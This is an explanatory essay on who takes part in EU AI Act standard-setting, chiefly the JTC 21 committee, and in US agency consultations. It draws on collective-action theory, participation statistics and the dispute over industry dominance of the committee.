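# Who takes part in AI standards bodies and public consultations, and who fills the gap when few do

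## Where are AI safety rules written, and how can an outsider take part?

Legislatures write only part of the rules for artificial intelligence. They set general duties, and other bodies work out what companies must do to meet them. Standards bodies do much of this work. They are usually private organisations in which experts agree on technical documents that others follow. Government agencies do some of the work after asking the public for comments, and companies do some among themselves. Outsiders can take part in most of these places, but how they do so varies and is seldom obvious.

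The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the clearest case. Apart from outright bans, its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use to sort job applicants. Companies that provide these systems must manage risks, check their data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The Act does not specify test methods or acceptable error rates. Article 10, for example, requires providers to examine their training data for possible biases and take appropriate steps against them. Davis and Schmidt (2025) point out in *Standardised bias?* that standards bodies will decide in practice what "appropriate" means.

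The EU has made product law this way since 1985, when its "New Approach" limited legislation to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. In Davis and Schmidt's view, this lets lawmakers keep the text general enough to outlast a change in technology, specialists supply knowledge that a parliament lacks, and companies learn what will satisfy the authorities. But the detail is not always technical. Experts disagree about what a fair system is, and a committee that settles the matter is making a political choice that, on some views, it has no mandate to make. The political scientists Hennessy and Mügge describe this as a dilemma for the EU, which has strong reasons both to delegate the detailed rules and to keep control of them.

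### The path of a European standard

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) governs European standard-setting and recognises three standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. They must publish a work programme at least once a year, so outsiders can see which standards are being prepared. They must also "encourage and facilitate" the participation of small firms, consumer organisations and environmental and social groups, though this duty does not guarantee these groups seats or votes. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. One of its standards, EN 18286 on quality management, has now been through every stage of the process.

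A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has requested to support a law. Before it adopts a request, the Commission must consult the standards bodies and the Annex III organisations, four EU-funded bodies that represent consumers, workers, the environment and small firms. A committee of member-state representatives then votes on the text. Other people can learn of planned requests from the Commission's *Notification system*, a public web page. For the AI Act, the Commission made its first request in May 2023 and replaced it in 2025. It asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The standards bodies may refuse a request, but only their member organisations for each country, the national standards bodies, can make that decision.

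Experts write the draft in JTC 21's working groups. They apply to join through their country's national standards body, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Some organisations can take part directly as partners or liaisons. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter post on the draft, Smith counts 17 such organisations, including the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. They can speak and comment but not vote.

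Seven European Commission officials also attend, according to the Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The officials have no vote and do not draft. They explain the law to the experts and warn them when a text is likely to be rejected. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts that existed at the time.

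This is the most closed part of the process. Working documents are on a platform that requires a personal login, and CEN-CENELEC's rules discourage sharing them with anyone outside the work. Under the code of conduct, participants who use information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes may not reveal who else attended or whom those people work for without their consent. Commission officials can log in to the platform, but they see only which national body appointed an expert, not the expert's employer.

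Once the draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC open it to public enquiry, the first stage at which people with no connection to the system can comment on it. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that stakeholders in any country with a CEN-CENELEC member may comment, even if they do not belong to the national standards body. The enquiry for EN 18286 ran for twelve weeks, from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, and the national bodies voted on the draft during the same period.

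Comments go first to the national standards bodies, which run the consultations. According to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a slide deck for member-state officials, the JTC 21 secretariat has asked these bodies to make sure that what they send on reflects a national consensus. A national body could therefore drop a lone objection before anyone in JTC 21 has read it. The drafters meet to work through the comments that reach them. If the Commission or another standards body comments on a draft, the Regulation requires an answer within three months, but it contains no such duty towards members of the public.

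A Formal Vote follows the enquiry, but CEN and CENELEC can now skip it for some delayed AI standards if the enquiry result is positive. Only national standards bodies can vote. Experts who worked on the text, companies, campaign groups and the Commission have no vote of their own. The vote on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard a month later.

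The Commission then assesses whether the standard does what the law and the request require. For AI, its own staff use a checklist to judge whether the text fits EU law, leaves no room for arbitrary choices and contains tests that others can reproduce. The Regulation gives the public no formal say at this stage, but a member state or the European Parliament can object before or after the Commission accepts the standard. The Commission cannot rewrite the technical content, but it can refuse the standard and, under Article 41 of the Act, write its own "common specifications" instead. In February 2026 it had no plans to write any.

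The Commission's judgement can matter a good deal. Adopting ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, would have saved time. The Commission rejected it as a way to meet the Act's quality-management requirement because the standard and the Act differ on what a "risk" is and what the management system is for, so JTC 21 had to write EN 18286.

If the Commission is satisfied with a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. This citation brings a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must accept that a provider following the standard meets the matching requirements of the Act unless they can prove otherwise. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates this effect for EN 18286 to 14 October 2026. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a company that doesn't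 use one has to show by other means that it complies, so most companies will presumably prefer to follow the standard.

Most of the other standards are unfinished. They were due first in April 2025 and then in August 2026, the month when the high-risk requirements, one of the best-known parts of the Act, were due to apply. In July 2026 the EU postponed those requirements. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists the late standards among the causes of a heavier burden on companies than lawmakers had expected. Slow work in a little-known committee therefore helped delay the requirements.

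### Two rulings, and what remains closed

The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, even though a private body writes it. The case, *James Elliott Construction*, began with a dispute over building material in Ireland. The Court also held that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring". Standards bodies normally sell harmonised standards, but two non-profit groups asked the Commission for copies. In *Public.Resource.Org*, in 2024, the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

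The rulings concern finished standards, and people disagree about what they mean for the drafting stage. In July 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, wanting the Commission to publish the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, the minutes and the working documents. The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so drafts and minutes fall outside the 2024 ruling, and that releasing them would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, read the ruling more cautiously. She wrote in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

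The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration, according to her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). Her office published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) two days later. In her view, the Commission broke no rule of good administration but should still make sure that the development of these standards becomes more open. For now, outsiders have a right to read the cited standard, but it is not settled whether they also have a right to know who wrote it.

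### When a government asks for comments

Governments also ask the public for input directly. US agencies do this in two ways that look alike to outsiders, because in both the agency publishes a notice and people send in documents.

Agencies make binding regulations through notice and comment, a procedure that dates back to the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a proposed rule, and anyone may comment in writing, without needing membership or an appointment. The agency must then consider the comments and answer the significant ones when it issues the final rule. Comments are not votes, and in law a thousand people making the same point do not outweigh one person with a better one. Comments have force because people can sue, and a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. The Commerce Department used this procedure in September 2024 to propose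 that developers of the most powerful AI models report regularly to the government. Agencies can often skip notice and comment for guidance and policy statements, which do not bind anyone in the same way.

A request for information asks the public questions before any draft exists. The White House issued one in February 2025 while preparing its AI Action Plan. A good idea can have more influence at this stage than after a draft is published, because officials may not yet have made up their minds. But while officials have a legal duty to consider comments on a proposed rule, they are free to ignore responses to a request for information. They don't have to reply, and a person whose submission they ignore has no decision to challenge in court.

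The European public enquiry falls somewhere between the two. As in notice and comment, people can comment on a draft, but an individual who does so has no comparable right to a reasoned answer.

### Codes of practice and consortia

A code of practice is a voluntary document that helps companies meet certain duties under the AI Act. The Commission has endorsed one for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. The Commission organises the drafting, so outsiders take part on its terms and not through national standards bodies. Following a code does not give a company the presumption of conformity, which only harmonised standards carry.

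A consortium is a membership group, mostly of companies, that writes specifications or shared practices outside the formal standards bodies. One example is the Frontier Model Forum, which four large AI developers founded in 2023 to work on safety practices. A consortium's members decide who may join, what membership costs and what to publish, and no general law obliges them to consult anyone. Their documents can still be put to official use. Under Regulation 1025/2012, the Commission may approve outside specifications for information technology if a non-profit organisation developed them and the market has accepted them. Public buyers may then refer to these specifications in their contracts.

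### What counts as taking part

People who disagree about participation are often counting different things. *Being allowed in* depends on the rules, which open a public enquiry to nearly everyone in Europe. *Being registered* means being on a committee's list. *Being active* means going to meetings, sending comments and drafting text. *Having influence* means changing the final document.

The four Annex III organisations all have representatives in JTC 21, but some take part more than others. By the Commission's account, the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, while the environmental organisation ECOS seems to follow the work without joining much in the technical discussions. KAN (2025), a German body for workplace safety in standardisation, observes that these organisations cannot keep up with all the meetings that might concern them. Small Business Standards,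 which represents small firms, chairs the working group responsible for the quality-management standard. This shows that it is active and suggests that it has influence, but doesn't prove it. To prove influence, somebody would have to compare successive drafts and trace each change to the person who asked for it, and the necessary drafts and minutes are mostly confidential.

In the argument over JTC 21, Corporate Europe Observatory complained that a few large companies dominate the work. The Commission answered, among other things, that any stakeholder can comment in the public enquiry. Both could be true, because the complaint is about who has influence and the answer is about who is allowed to take part.

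"Low participation" can mean that few people take part, or that those who do come from a narrow range of backgrounds. JTC 21 does not obviously lack people. Its secretariat reported in September 2025 that participants came from more than 20 countries and that many of the experts were new to standards work. Whether their backgrounds are too narrow is disputed. A consultation that receives only a dozen replies may still include replies from a manufacturer, a union, a hospital and a university. Recruiting more people helps when there are too few, but it does little for a narrow committee if the recruits come from the same companies as the existing members.

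## Why do so few people take part in obscure rulemaking, and who does?

Public enquiries in Europe and notice and comment in the United States are open to almost anyone, but few people use them. Economists and political scientists have an explanation that doesn't depend on apathy and also accounts for the people who do take part.

### Three theories

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which challenged the assumption, then common in the social sciences, that people who share an interest will act on it. Suppose that a million job applicants would all gain from a strict standard for hiring software. An applicant who spends a month fighting for it gives up the whole month but gets only a millionth of the benefit. If she does nothing, she gets the same standard as everyone else. So she and the others do nothing, even if all million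 of them agree about what they want.

Small groups escape this trap more easily. In what Olson calls a "privileged" group, at least one member gains so much that it would pay for the whole effort alone. In an "intermediate" group, no member would do that, but there are few enough members to notice when one shirks, so they can strike a bargain. In a large, "latent" group, nobody notices, and people contribute only if a "selective incentive" rewards or compels them individually. The American Medical Association, for example, provided doctors with scientific journals, and could then lobby as a by-product of its other work.

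Olson used this to explain why business lobbies so effectively in a democracy where businesspeople have few votes. Most industries contain only a few firms. Of 421 American trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. A large firm that wants something no other firm wants is a "group of one" and has no free-riders. He did not think business as a whole had the same advantage, since all the firms in a country make up a latent group.

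For a technical AI rule, Olson's theory predicts that the few companies building the largest models will send people. The thousands of small firms that put AI into their products mostly won't, and neither will the millions of people whom those products rank and score. Trade unions and consumer organisations may take part, because they already exist for other reasons, but they have to weigh the standard against the rest of their work. It is harder to predict whether charities will take part. Olson thought his theory was not particularly useful for philanthropic groups, whose staff may care about a cause without gaining anything from it.

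He also pointed out that the typical member of a large committee has little reason to study the papers closely, because a sound decision benefits everyone in the room, whoever did the reading. This would help explain why a standards committee can have many registered experts but few active ones.

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson distinguished four cases by how a policy distributes its costs and benefits. When a few people benefit and the public bears the costs, the result is "client politics", and the beneficiaries usually get their way with little controversy. When one organised group gains at the expense of another, both groups fight over the policy. When costs and benefits both fall on nearly everyone, interest groups have little reason to get involved, and the outcome depends on what the majority thinks. When a few people bear the costs and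 the public benefits, the policy needs an "entrepreneur", such as a politician or campaigner, who can mobilise people who would not have organised themselves.

Most AI safety requirements seem to need Wilson's entrepreneur, because the developers pay and the benefit goes to people who may never learn that a system assessed them. But an entrepreneur who got a law through parliament has often moved on by the time a committee discusses how many test cases are enough. Other clauses in the same document could attract different people. An exemption for one type of product is client politics. A clause that divides responsibility between the developer of a model and the company that builds a product on it sets two industries against each other, so the committee can expect to hear from both.

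Pepper Culpepper, also a political scientist, added public attention as a factor. His *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) compares the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Company managers tended to get the rules they wanted as long as voters weren't interested, largely because politicians and journalists deferred to the managers' expertise. Managers did worse on subjects that made voters angry, such as executive pay.

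Although AI gets a lot of attention, Culpepper's argument depends on whether people notice the particular rule. Someone can worry a great deal about AI without ever having heard of EN 18286. If he is right, companies should do well in a committee like JTC 21 until one of its decisions becomes a scandal. Even then, a scandal might not fill the committee's empty seats. On Olson's reasoning, one more volunteer would still make almost no difference to the outcome, so most people would still stay away. The change would come from politicians who stopped deferring to the experts.

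### A worked example

Much of this reasoning fits into one line. A person or firm takes part if

*p* × *S* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that taking part changes the outcome, *S* is what that change would be worth to the participant, and *C* is the cost of taking part.

A hypothetical draft standard may or may not require an independent bias test for hiring software. A developer and a small firm want to avoid the test, while a charity and a citizen want to keep it. All the numbers in this example are invented.

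| Participant | Stake (*S*) | Chance of changing the outcome (*p*) | Expected gain (*p* × *S*) | Cost (*C*) | Takes part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | €20 million | 5% | €1 million | €150,000 | Yes |
| Small firm | €200,000 | 1% | €2,000 | €40,000 | No |
| Charity | €1 million | 2% | €20,000 | €60,000 | No |
| Citizen | €50 | 1 in 100,000 | €0.0005 | €100 | No |

The charity's stake, the least natural of these figures, is the most it would spend to be sure of keeping the test.

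Taking part is worthwhile for the developer if its chance of winning is above 0.75%. The citizen would stay at home even if she were certain to win, because the day she would spend reading the draft is worth more to her than the test. If ten million citizens are in her position, their combined stake is €500 million, 25 times the developer's, but they stay away because each has too little at stake to justify the time.

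Who takes part depends partly on the costs. If the developer's expert can follow five standards at once, each costs only €30,000, which is one reason the same companies keep taking part. The small firm can't justify a seat on the committee, but it might send a comment to the public enquiry. If the comment takes half a day, costs €300 and has a 1 in 500 chance of success, the expected gain is €400, so it is just worth writing. With a grant of €50,000, the charity would take part too.

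The chance in the formula is how much the participant's own presence changes the likelihood of the outcome. If two other developers are already arguing against the test, a third adds little and may prefer to let them pay for the effort. Large companies can free-ride too, and trade associations are partly a way to prevent that.

Real stakes can be far larger than the invented ones. *Lobbying with Lawyers*, an analysis of share prices, links listed banks' participation in US Federal Reserve rulemaking after 2010 to $7 billion in excess returns. The formula leaves out people who take part from duty, anger or professional curiosity, and it cannot easily explain the many who write a letter knowing that it will change nothing.

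### Who comments on American rules

The best evidence on who takes part comes from the United States, where agencies publish the comments they receive. Marissa Golden's *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998), an early attempt to count them, examined eleven rules from three federal agencies responsible for the environment, road safety and housing. Businesses and their associations sent most of the comments on the environmental and road-safety rules, and ordinary citizens sent almost none. The housing rules drew a more mixed group, including public bodies and advocacy organisations. Eleven rules is a small sample, but the contrast fits Wilson's argument, since housing rules affect organised bodies other than companies.

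The Volcker rule is a useful test because the public did notice it. This part of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, restricts banks from trading on their own account and investing in hedge funds. Congress left many of the definitions to regulators, who asked for views before drafting the rule. Krawiec (2013), in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, examined the roughly 8,000 letters that arrived. Of these, 7,316, or 91%, were versions of one form letter that campaign groups had given to their members. Another 515 individuals wrote their own letters, which averaged 86 words and mostly expressed anger at the banks. Very few addressed the question at hand, which was how regulators should define the restricted trading. The longest industry letter was 19,500 words and, like many other industry letters, cited statutes, cases and data to support its arguments.

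Krawiec also had the regulators' meeting logs, which researchers rarely see for this early stage. Between July 2010 and October 2011, banks and other financial firms, their trade groups and their lawyers accounted for 93.1% of the logged contacts about the rule. The other 6.9%, or 31 contacts, included those with the senators who had sponsored the provision and with Paul Volcker himself. JPMorgan Chase alone had 27. There were fewer separate meetings than contacts, because a meeting with several banks appears once for each bank. Contacts with unions and public-interest groups were counted the same way, and four of their five contacts with the Securities and Exchange Commission came from a single meeting.

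So public attention produced thousands of letters and very little detailed work. The formula can explain this, because a form letter takes a minute to send, while a legal argument about the meaning of "proprietary trading" takes a specialist weeks. The same split appears outside banking. Reviewing earlier research on rulemaking in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, Holm and Goodwin (2025) describe individuals who send mass comments with little new information and organised interests that send enormous comments, apparently to build a record for later lawsuits.

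Rules on other subjects can also draw many comments. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Bridging the Participation Gap* covers five climate and energy rules from the Biden administration, which drew 52,715 comments in total. A technical AI rule is unlikely to attract so many commenters, and if it did, the Volcker letters suggest that they might not say much about the technical part.

Krawiec studied only one rule, and counting participants can't show how they differ from those who didn't take part. For *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, a draft paper, Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024) collected all 264,709 comments on the rules that seven agencies wrote under the Dodd-Frank Act up to 2018. They set aside individuals, most of whom had sent form letters, and matched 52,672 of the comments to 5,869 organisations whose wealth they could look up. They then compared these organisations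 with similar ones that had never commented.

In every category, the organisations that commented were richer. The average credit union that commented had $675 million in assets, against $183 million for one that did not. For non-profits outside banking and industry associations, the figures were about $98 million and $9 million. The pattern was less steep for publicly traded companies, whose predicted chance of commenting rose from about 7% for a company worth $1 billion to about 14% for one worth $1 trillion.

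Wealth explains only part of who comments. Twelve per cent of commercial banks commented on at least one rule, compared with 3% of savings associations, 2% of credit unions and 0.2% of other non-profits. Some of that gap comes from the banks' size, so Carpenter and colleagues also compared institutions with equal assets. At about $1 billion in assets, a commercial bank had a 29% chance of commenting and a non-profit savings association had a 12% chance. Both could presumably have paid for a lawyer, but the commercial bank seems to have had more reason to hire one, which in the formula is a difference in *S*, not *C*.

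These are correlations, and bank regulation involves more money than most rules do, but the figures fit Olson's theory rather well. Even among commercial banks, which the rules affected directly, 88% never commented under their own name. Most of the industry's comments come from a few large firms and their associations, and most companies, like most of the public, don't take part.

### What a seat on an AI standards committee costs

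Writing to a US agency takes an afternoon, or some weeks for a serious comment, while joining a standards committee takes years. For *Inclusive AI governance*, a report for the British research body the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) interviewed members of JTC 21 and civil society representatives and held a workshop for groups that were not involved. She had few interviewees, partly because the names of JTC 21's experts were generally not public. Her findings therefore describe the obstacles better than they measure how many organisations each one stops.

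The outside groups cited time more often than any other obstacle. A European or international standard takes two to five years to develop, and closer to five in a new field like AI. Philippe Saint-Aubin, who represented the trade union confederation ETUC in JTC 21, estimated the work at two to ten hours a month for each standard. The work is heaviest near the end, when the experts negotiate over the comments on a draft. At those rates, one standard takes between 120 and 600 hours over five years, and JTC 21 is writing several at once. Galvagna thinks an organisation would probably need more than one full-time expert to take an active part in all the AI standards that matter to it.

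A charity with one policy officer also can't save time by attending only the meetings about the clause it cares about. The civil society representatives told Galvagna that they had to attend all or nearly all meetings for the other experts to take them seriously. Saint-Aubin advised joining during the dull early stages to earn a hearing in the important ones. Some national standards bodies make attendance a formal requirement. According to Chiara Giovannini of the consumer organisation ANEC, national consumer groups that missed meetings lost their good standing, and the committees then disregarded their contributions.

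Taking part is also expensive. Some national standards bodies charge for a committee seat, and members who attend meetings in person have to pay for travel and hotels. But the main expense is salaries. David Filip, who leads international work on AI trustworthiness and takes part in JTC 21, observed that few organisations except large companies can pay people to do standards work full time.

Newcomers then have to follow the discussion. Mary Towers of Britain's Trades Union Congress called the jargon "a real barrier" and said that missing one meeting could leave an inexperienced representative lost. The confidentiality rules make it harder to prepare, because outsiders cannot read old drafts and minutes to learn how a committee works. In the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, Yeung and Shaw count this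 lack of public scrutiny among the process's serious shortcomings and argue that it allows well-resourced companies to shape standards to suit themselves.

Many organisations could not have joined at European level even if they had found the time. To become a liaison, an organisation had to have members in at least four countries, and fewer than a quarter of the workshop groups Galvagna surveyed met this requirement. None could have qualified as an Annex III organisation, which needs mandates from two-thirds of EU member states. They could still apply through their national standards body, where company representatives usually outnumber everyone else.

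The reward for taking part may also be small. ETUC commented on a 60-page standard and found its suggestions in one footnote. ANEC worked on another for six years and changed a single line. Filip thought that even industry experts were "lucky" to see one to three lines of their own in a final text. If he is right, *p* is low for everyone, and companies keep taking part because their stakes are high enough to make up for it.

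These obstacles can change. In 2023 Galvagna's interviewees could name only one liaison organisation in JTC 21, an auditing group called ForHumanity. By the time of the enquiry on EN 18286, Smith counted 17 partners and liaisons, although his count includes bodies such as ETUC that were already taking part by another route. The AI Act had become law in the meantime, which made the standards matter more.

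### Contentment, delegation or exclusion?

People also stay away from meetings because they are happy for somebody else to go. Few people have a view on how an AI system should store its logs, and most would rather leave that to a competent engineer. A small bank that pays its trade association to comment has sensibly delegated the job. Towers did something similar. ETUC emailed her the documents, and she sent back comments when she had time. If most absence is of this kind, low attendance at a committee is no more worrying than low attendance at a well-run company's shareholders' meeting.

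A rights group may also do better to spend its time elsewhere. JTC 21's experts, both technologists and those from civil society, told Galvagna that they avoided deciding what level of risk to people's rights is acceptable because they thought this was a job for lawmakers. By that reasoning, a group with one lobbyist should send her to the European Parliament. But Giovannini pointed out that even a dull record-keeping procedure can affect whether somebody can challenge a decision later, and a committee of engineers may not notice this.

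The evidence on motives is mixed. None of the outside groups in Galvagna's survey was certain that it could spare the time, and most were certain that they could not. They may really have lacked the time, but people also say this about things they consider unimportant. Giovannini once asked a coalition of fifteen organisations that specialised in AI policy how to reword some vague requirements in the draft AI Act, because she was worried about how standards bodies would interpret them, and got no replies. Answering an email takes little effort, so the burden of joining a committee can't explain why nobody replied. The groups may have trusted ANEC to handle it, felt they lacked the expertise, or not seen why it mattered.

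The Volcker rule presents a similar puzzle. Its sponsors said it would protect banks' customers from conflicts of interest, and large institutional investors are among those customers. These investors could easily have afforded to take part, but Krawiec found them largely missing from the early stage. Their main association sent a supportive letter of under 300 words. It seems more likely that they were content with the rule, or had less at stake than its sponsors supposed, than that they were excluded.

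Carpenter and colleagues found that when the Federal Reserve drew up its limits on debit card fees, officials held several individual meetings with large banks and none with a small one. The law exempted small banks from the limits, but they had told the regulator in writing that the limits would hurt them anyway by pushing down fees across the market.

Surveys could separate these explanations better than attendance lists can. A researcher would first ask absentees whether they knew about the draft, since nobody can be content with a rule they have never heard of. The researcher would then explain it to a sample of them and ask whether they agreed with the result. Contentment is a fair description if these informed absentees mostly accept the committee's text, but not if they object to it and say they couldn't afford to come.

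If the people who stay away have delegated the work, they should be able to name a delegate who reports back to them and whom they could replace. A trade association that consults its members meets these conditions more easily than an expert who happens to work for a charity.

A more direct test would lower the cost of taking part by offering paid time and training to some organisations, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest. Contented organisations would mostly decline, or would attend and ask for nothing. Researchers would have to observe what participants did in the meetings, since a grant can also attract people who mainly want the money.

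Towers found a small piece of such evidence by accident. She thought that few trade unionists knew standards had anything to do with their work, so she organised a training session with ETUC. Several of her colleagues were then interested enough to attend a workshop on the design of a British hub for AI standards. They hadn't taken part before because they didn't know there was anything to attend, not because they were content with the standards or couldn't afford to join the committee.

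## Who sits on the committee that writes the EU's AI Act standards?

JTC 21 has about 200 registered experts. Its membership list is confidential and doesn't name their employers. A campaign group searched the internet to find out whom the experts work for and concluded that companies and consultants were in the majority. The committee then surveyed its members, and the European Commission has used the results to argue roughly the opposite.

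### A count from LinkedIn

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory published its count in *Bias baked in* in January 2025. It searched LinkedIn for variants of "JTC21" and noted who claimed to be involved. It also added people whom others had clearly described as members, and a few more from conference pages and similar sources. The final list had 143 names.

| Group | People | Share of the 143 |
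|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Not described | 29 | 20% |

The 29 people in the last row are those left after subtracting the other categories. They presumably include public officials and staff of the national standards bodies, who have no category of their own. Companies and consultancies together have 78 people, or 55%, which is the starting point for the group's claim that industry dominates the committee.

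More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, most of which had only one person on the list. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four current employees each, Amazon had two and Google had at least one. This roughly fits Olson's theory, which predicts that the companies with the most at stake will send the most people. But these five companies account for only about a tenth of the list (about 15 of 143 names), or 18% if we add the 11 members who used to work for one of them. The group later complained that a few large companies dominate JTC 21, but if they do, it is by some means other than holding most of the seats.

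Corporate Europe Observatory says that its list is incomplete and that it could not confirm every name, although several insiders thought the list looked accurate. It sees no reason to think that some kinds of member are more likely than others to mention the committee online, but a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has much more reason to put JTC 21 on a LinkedIn profile than a civil servant does. The count may therefore overrepresent consultants and underrepresent officials.

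The European Commission acknowledged in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that "the industry still represents the majority of participants". It added that more than 200 experts were on the register and that there were no official figures yet.

### The committee's own survey

The figures were supposed to come from JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness. Small Business Standards and ETUC proposed the group, and an ETUC representative has chaired it since it started work in January 2023. In March 2025 it sent out a questionnaire asking people about their nationality, their gender and the interests they represented.

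ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that 146 of 195 eligible members and observers responded. That 75% response rate is good for a voluntary questionnaire, though the newsletter warns that there is no full guarantee the replies are representative. JTC 21 has put a summary on its website, and the results are also on the committee's internal platform.

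In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman that, based on the survey, more than half of JTC 21's experts came from civil society, public authorities or academia, or were independents. Thirteen months earlier, it had said that most came from industry. In its 2026 statement, the Commission gave no figure for any of the four groups and did not explain who counted as an independent. It also referred to the experts in JTC 21 when it could only have meant those who replied to the survey.

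### How both counts can be true

The split depends heavily on how "independents" are classified. Self-employed consultants might well call themselves independent. Corporate Europe Observatory counted consultants as industry, partly because they do not have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent. If all 24 independents were moved to the other side, companies would have 38% of the LinkedIn count and everybody else 62%.

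That 62% assumes that none of the 29 undescribed people speak for industry and that all 24 consultants are independent. At least four of the consultants probably wouldn't count as independent, because Deloitte and Ernst & Young, two of the world's largest consultancies, each had more than one person on the committee. But if the 29 are all officials, standards staff and the like, the non-industry side would need only seven consultants who call themselves independent for a majority.

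Of the 195 people eligible for the survey, 49 also didn't reply. "More than half" of the 146 replies means at least 74 people. If all 49 came from industry, those 74 would be only 38% of everyone eligible. If none did, that group's share would be 63%. The table gives the same calculation for larger majorities among the replies.

| Replies from outside industry | Share of all 195 if the 49 absentees are all from industry | Share of all 195 if none of them are |
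|---|---|---|
| 74 of 146 (51%) | 38% | 63% |
| 88 of 146 (60%) | 45% | 70% |
| 98 of 146 (67%) | 50% | 75% |

So the Commission could be certain of a non-industry majority in the whole committee only if about two-thirds of the replies came from outside industry. The members who didn't reply are unlikely to be all from industry or all from outside it. They may lean towards industry, though, because people who care about the committee's diversity were probably a little more willing to answer a questionnaire about it.

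The two counts could be consistent even if both put each member in the same category. Suppose JTC 21 had 100 members from companies and consultancies and 95 others. Corporate Europe Observatory would get exactly its result if it found 78 of the 100 and 65 of the 95. The survey would show a bare majority for the others if 72 of the 100 and 74 of the 95 replied. These differences are small, and one would expect industry members to be slightly easier to find on LinkedIn and the others to be slightly keener to answer the survey. People may also have joined or left between the two counts.

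The committee probably splits roughly in half, and which half is larger depends on where consultants are counted. That would still be unusual, since the Commission says clearly more civil society experts take part in this work than in standards for other product-safety laws.

Even if most of the committee's members come from outside industry, few represent civil society. Corporate Europe Observatory found only 13 people from civil society organisations, and they would still be a small minority if the LinkedIn search had missed another 13. The other members from outside industry are academics, officials and independents, who may want quite different things. For example, a ministry that hopes to attract AI companies could easily want a lighter standard than a company that earns its money by testing products.

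### Votes and drafting

The national standards bodies hold the votes in JTC 21, so a headcount of participants doesn't show how much influence each one has. A draft passes only if enough of these bodies support it and they represent a large enough share of the population. They can stop a text that the working groups have finished, as they did in January 2026 with the first draft of the quality-management standard.

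Each national body forms its position in a "mirror committee", a national group that follows the European work. A few bodies publish who sits on theirs, and these lists are firmer evidence than LinkedIn profiles. Corporate Europe Observatory counted three of them:

| Country | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | More than half | About 20% | 2 of 89 members |
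| Netherlands | 30 of 52 members | Not given | Fewer organisations than Philips had branches |

The British body still takes part in European standardisation after Brexit. In all three countries, industry has a clearer majority than it seems to have in JTC 21, and civil society has a smaller share. Three countries are a small sample, though, and countries that publish their lists may differ from those that don't. An expert from a rights group who persuades a working group can still lose when the draft goes to these national committees for a vote.

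A company with offices in several countries can join the national body in each of them. An anonymous expert described people from seven countries voicing very similar opinions, which looked like consensus until it turned out that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, told the group on the record that she had seen an expert defend a comment by a colleague from the same company who was representing another country. According to the group's sources, people at a JTC 21 meeting learn only a speaker's name and country. Because the committee works by consensus, colleagues speaking for different countries can make a text seem more widely supported than it is.

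Some company employees also lead national delegations. Microsoft staff regularly headed at least three, including Ireland's. A head of delegation has to present the position the national body has agreed on, so Microsoft can't simply tell its employee how to vote. One JTC 21 expert thought the influence was subtler, because a skilled delegate can "abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object".

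The group also objected to a plenary meeting in February 2024 that the Irish body and Microsoft hosted jointly in the company's Dublin office. The European Commission answered that national bodies take turns as host and choose the venue, and that a university hosted the next meeting, in Bath. Amazon sponsored the plenary in Turin that November. Such hospitality may earn companies some goodwill, but it seems less important than the delegations.

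An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. If JTC 21 is similar, the affiliations of 195 people are a poor guide to who shapes the text. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, pointed out that a draft often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on, say, risk management can submit it and so set the framework that everyone else works within.

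The few civil society experts in the working groups are also very active, and they told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were winning better protection for people's rights.

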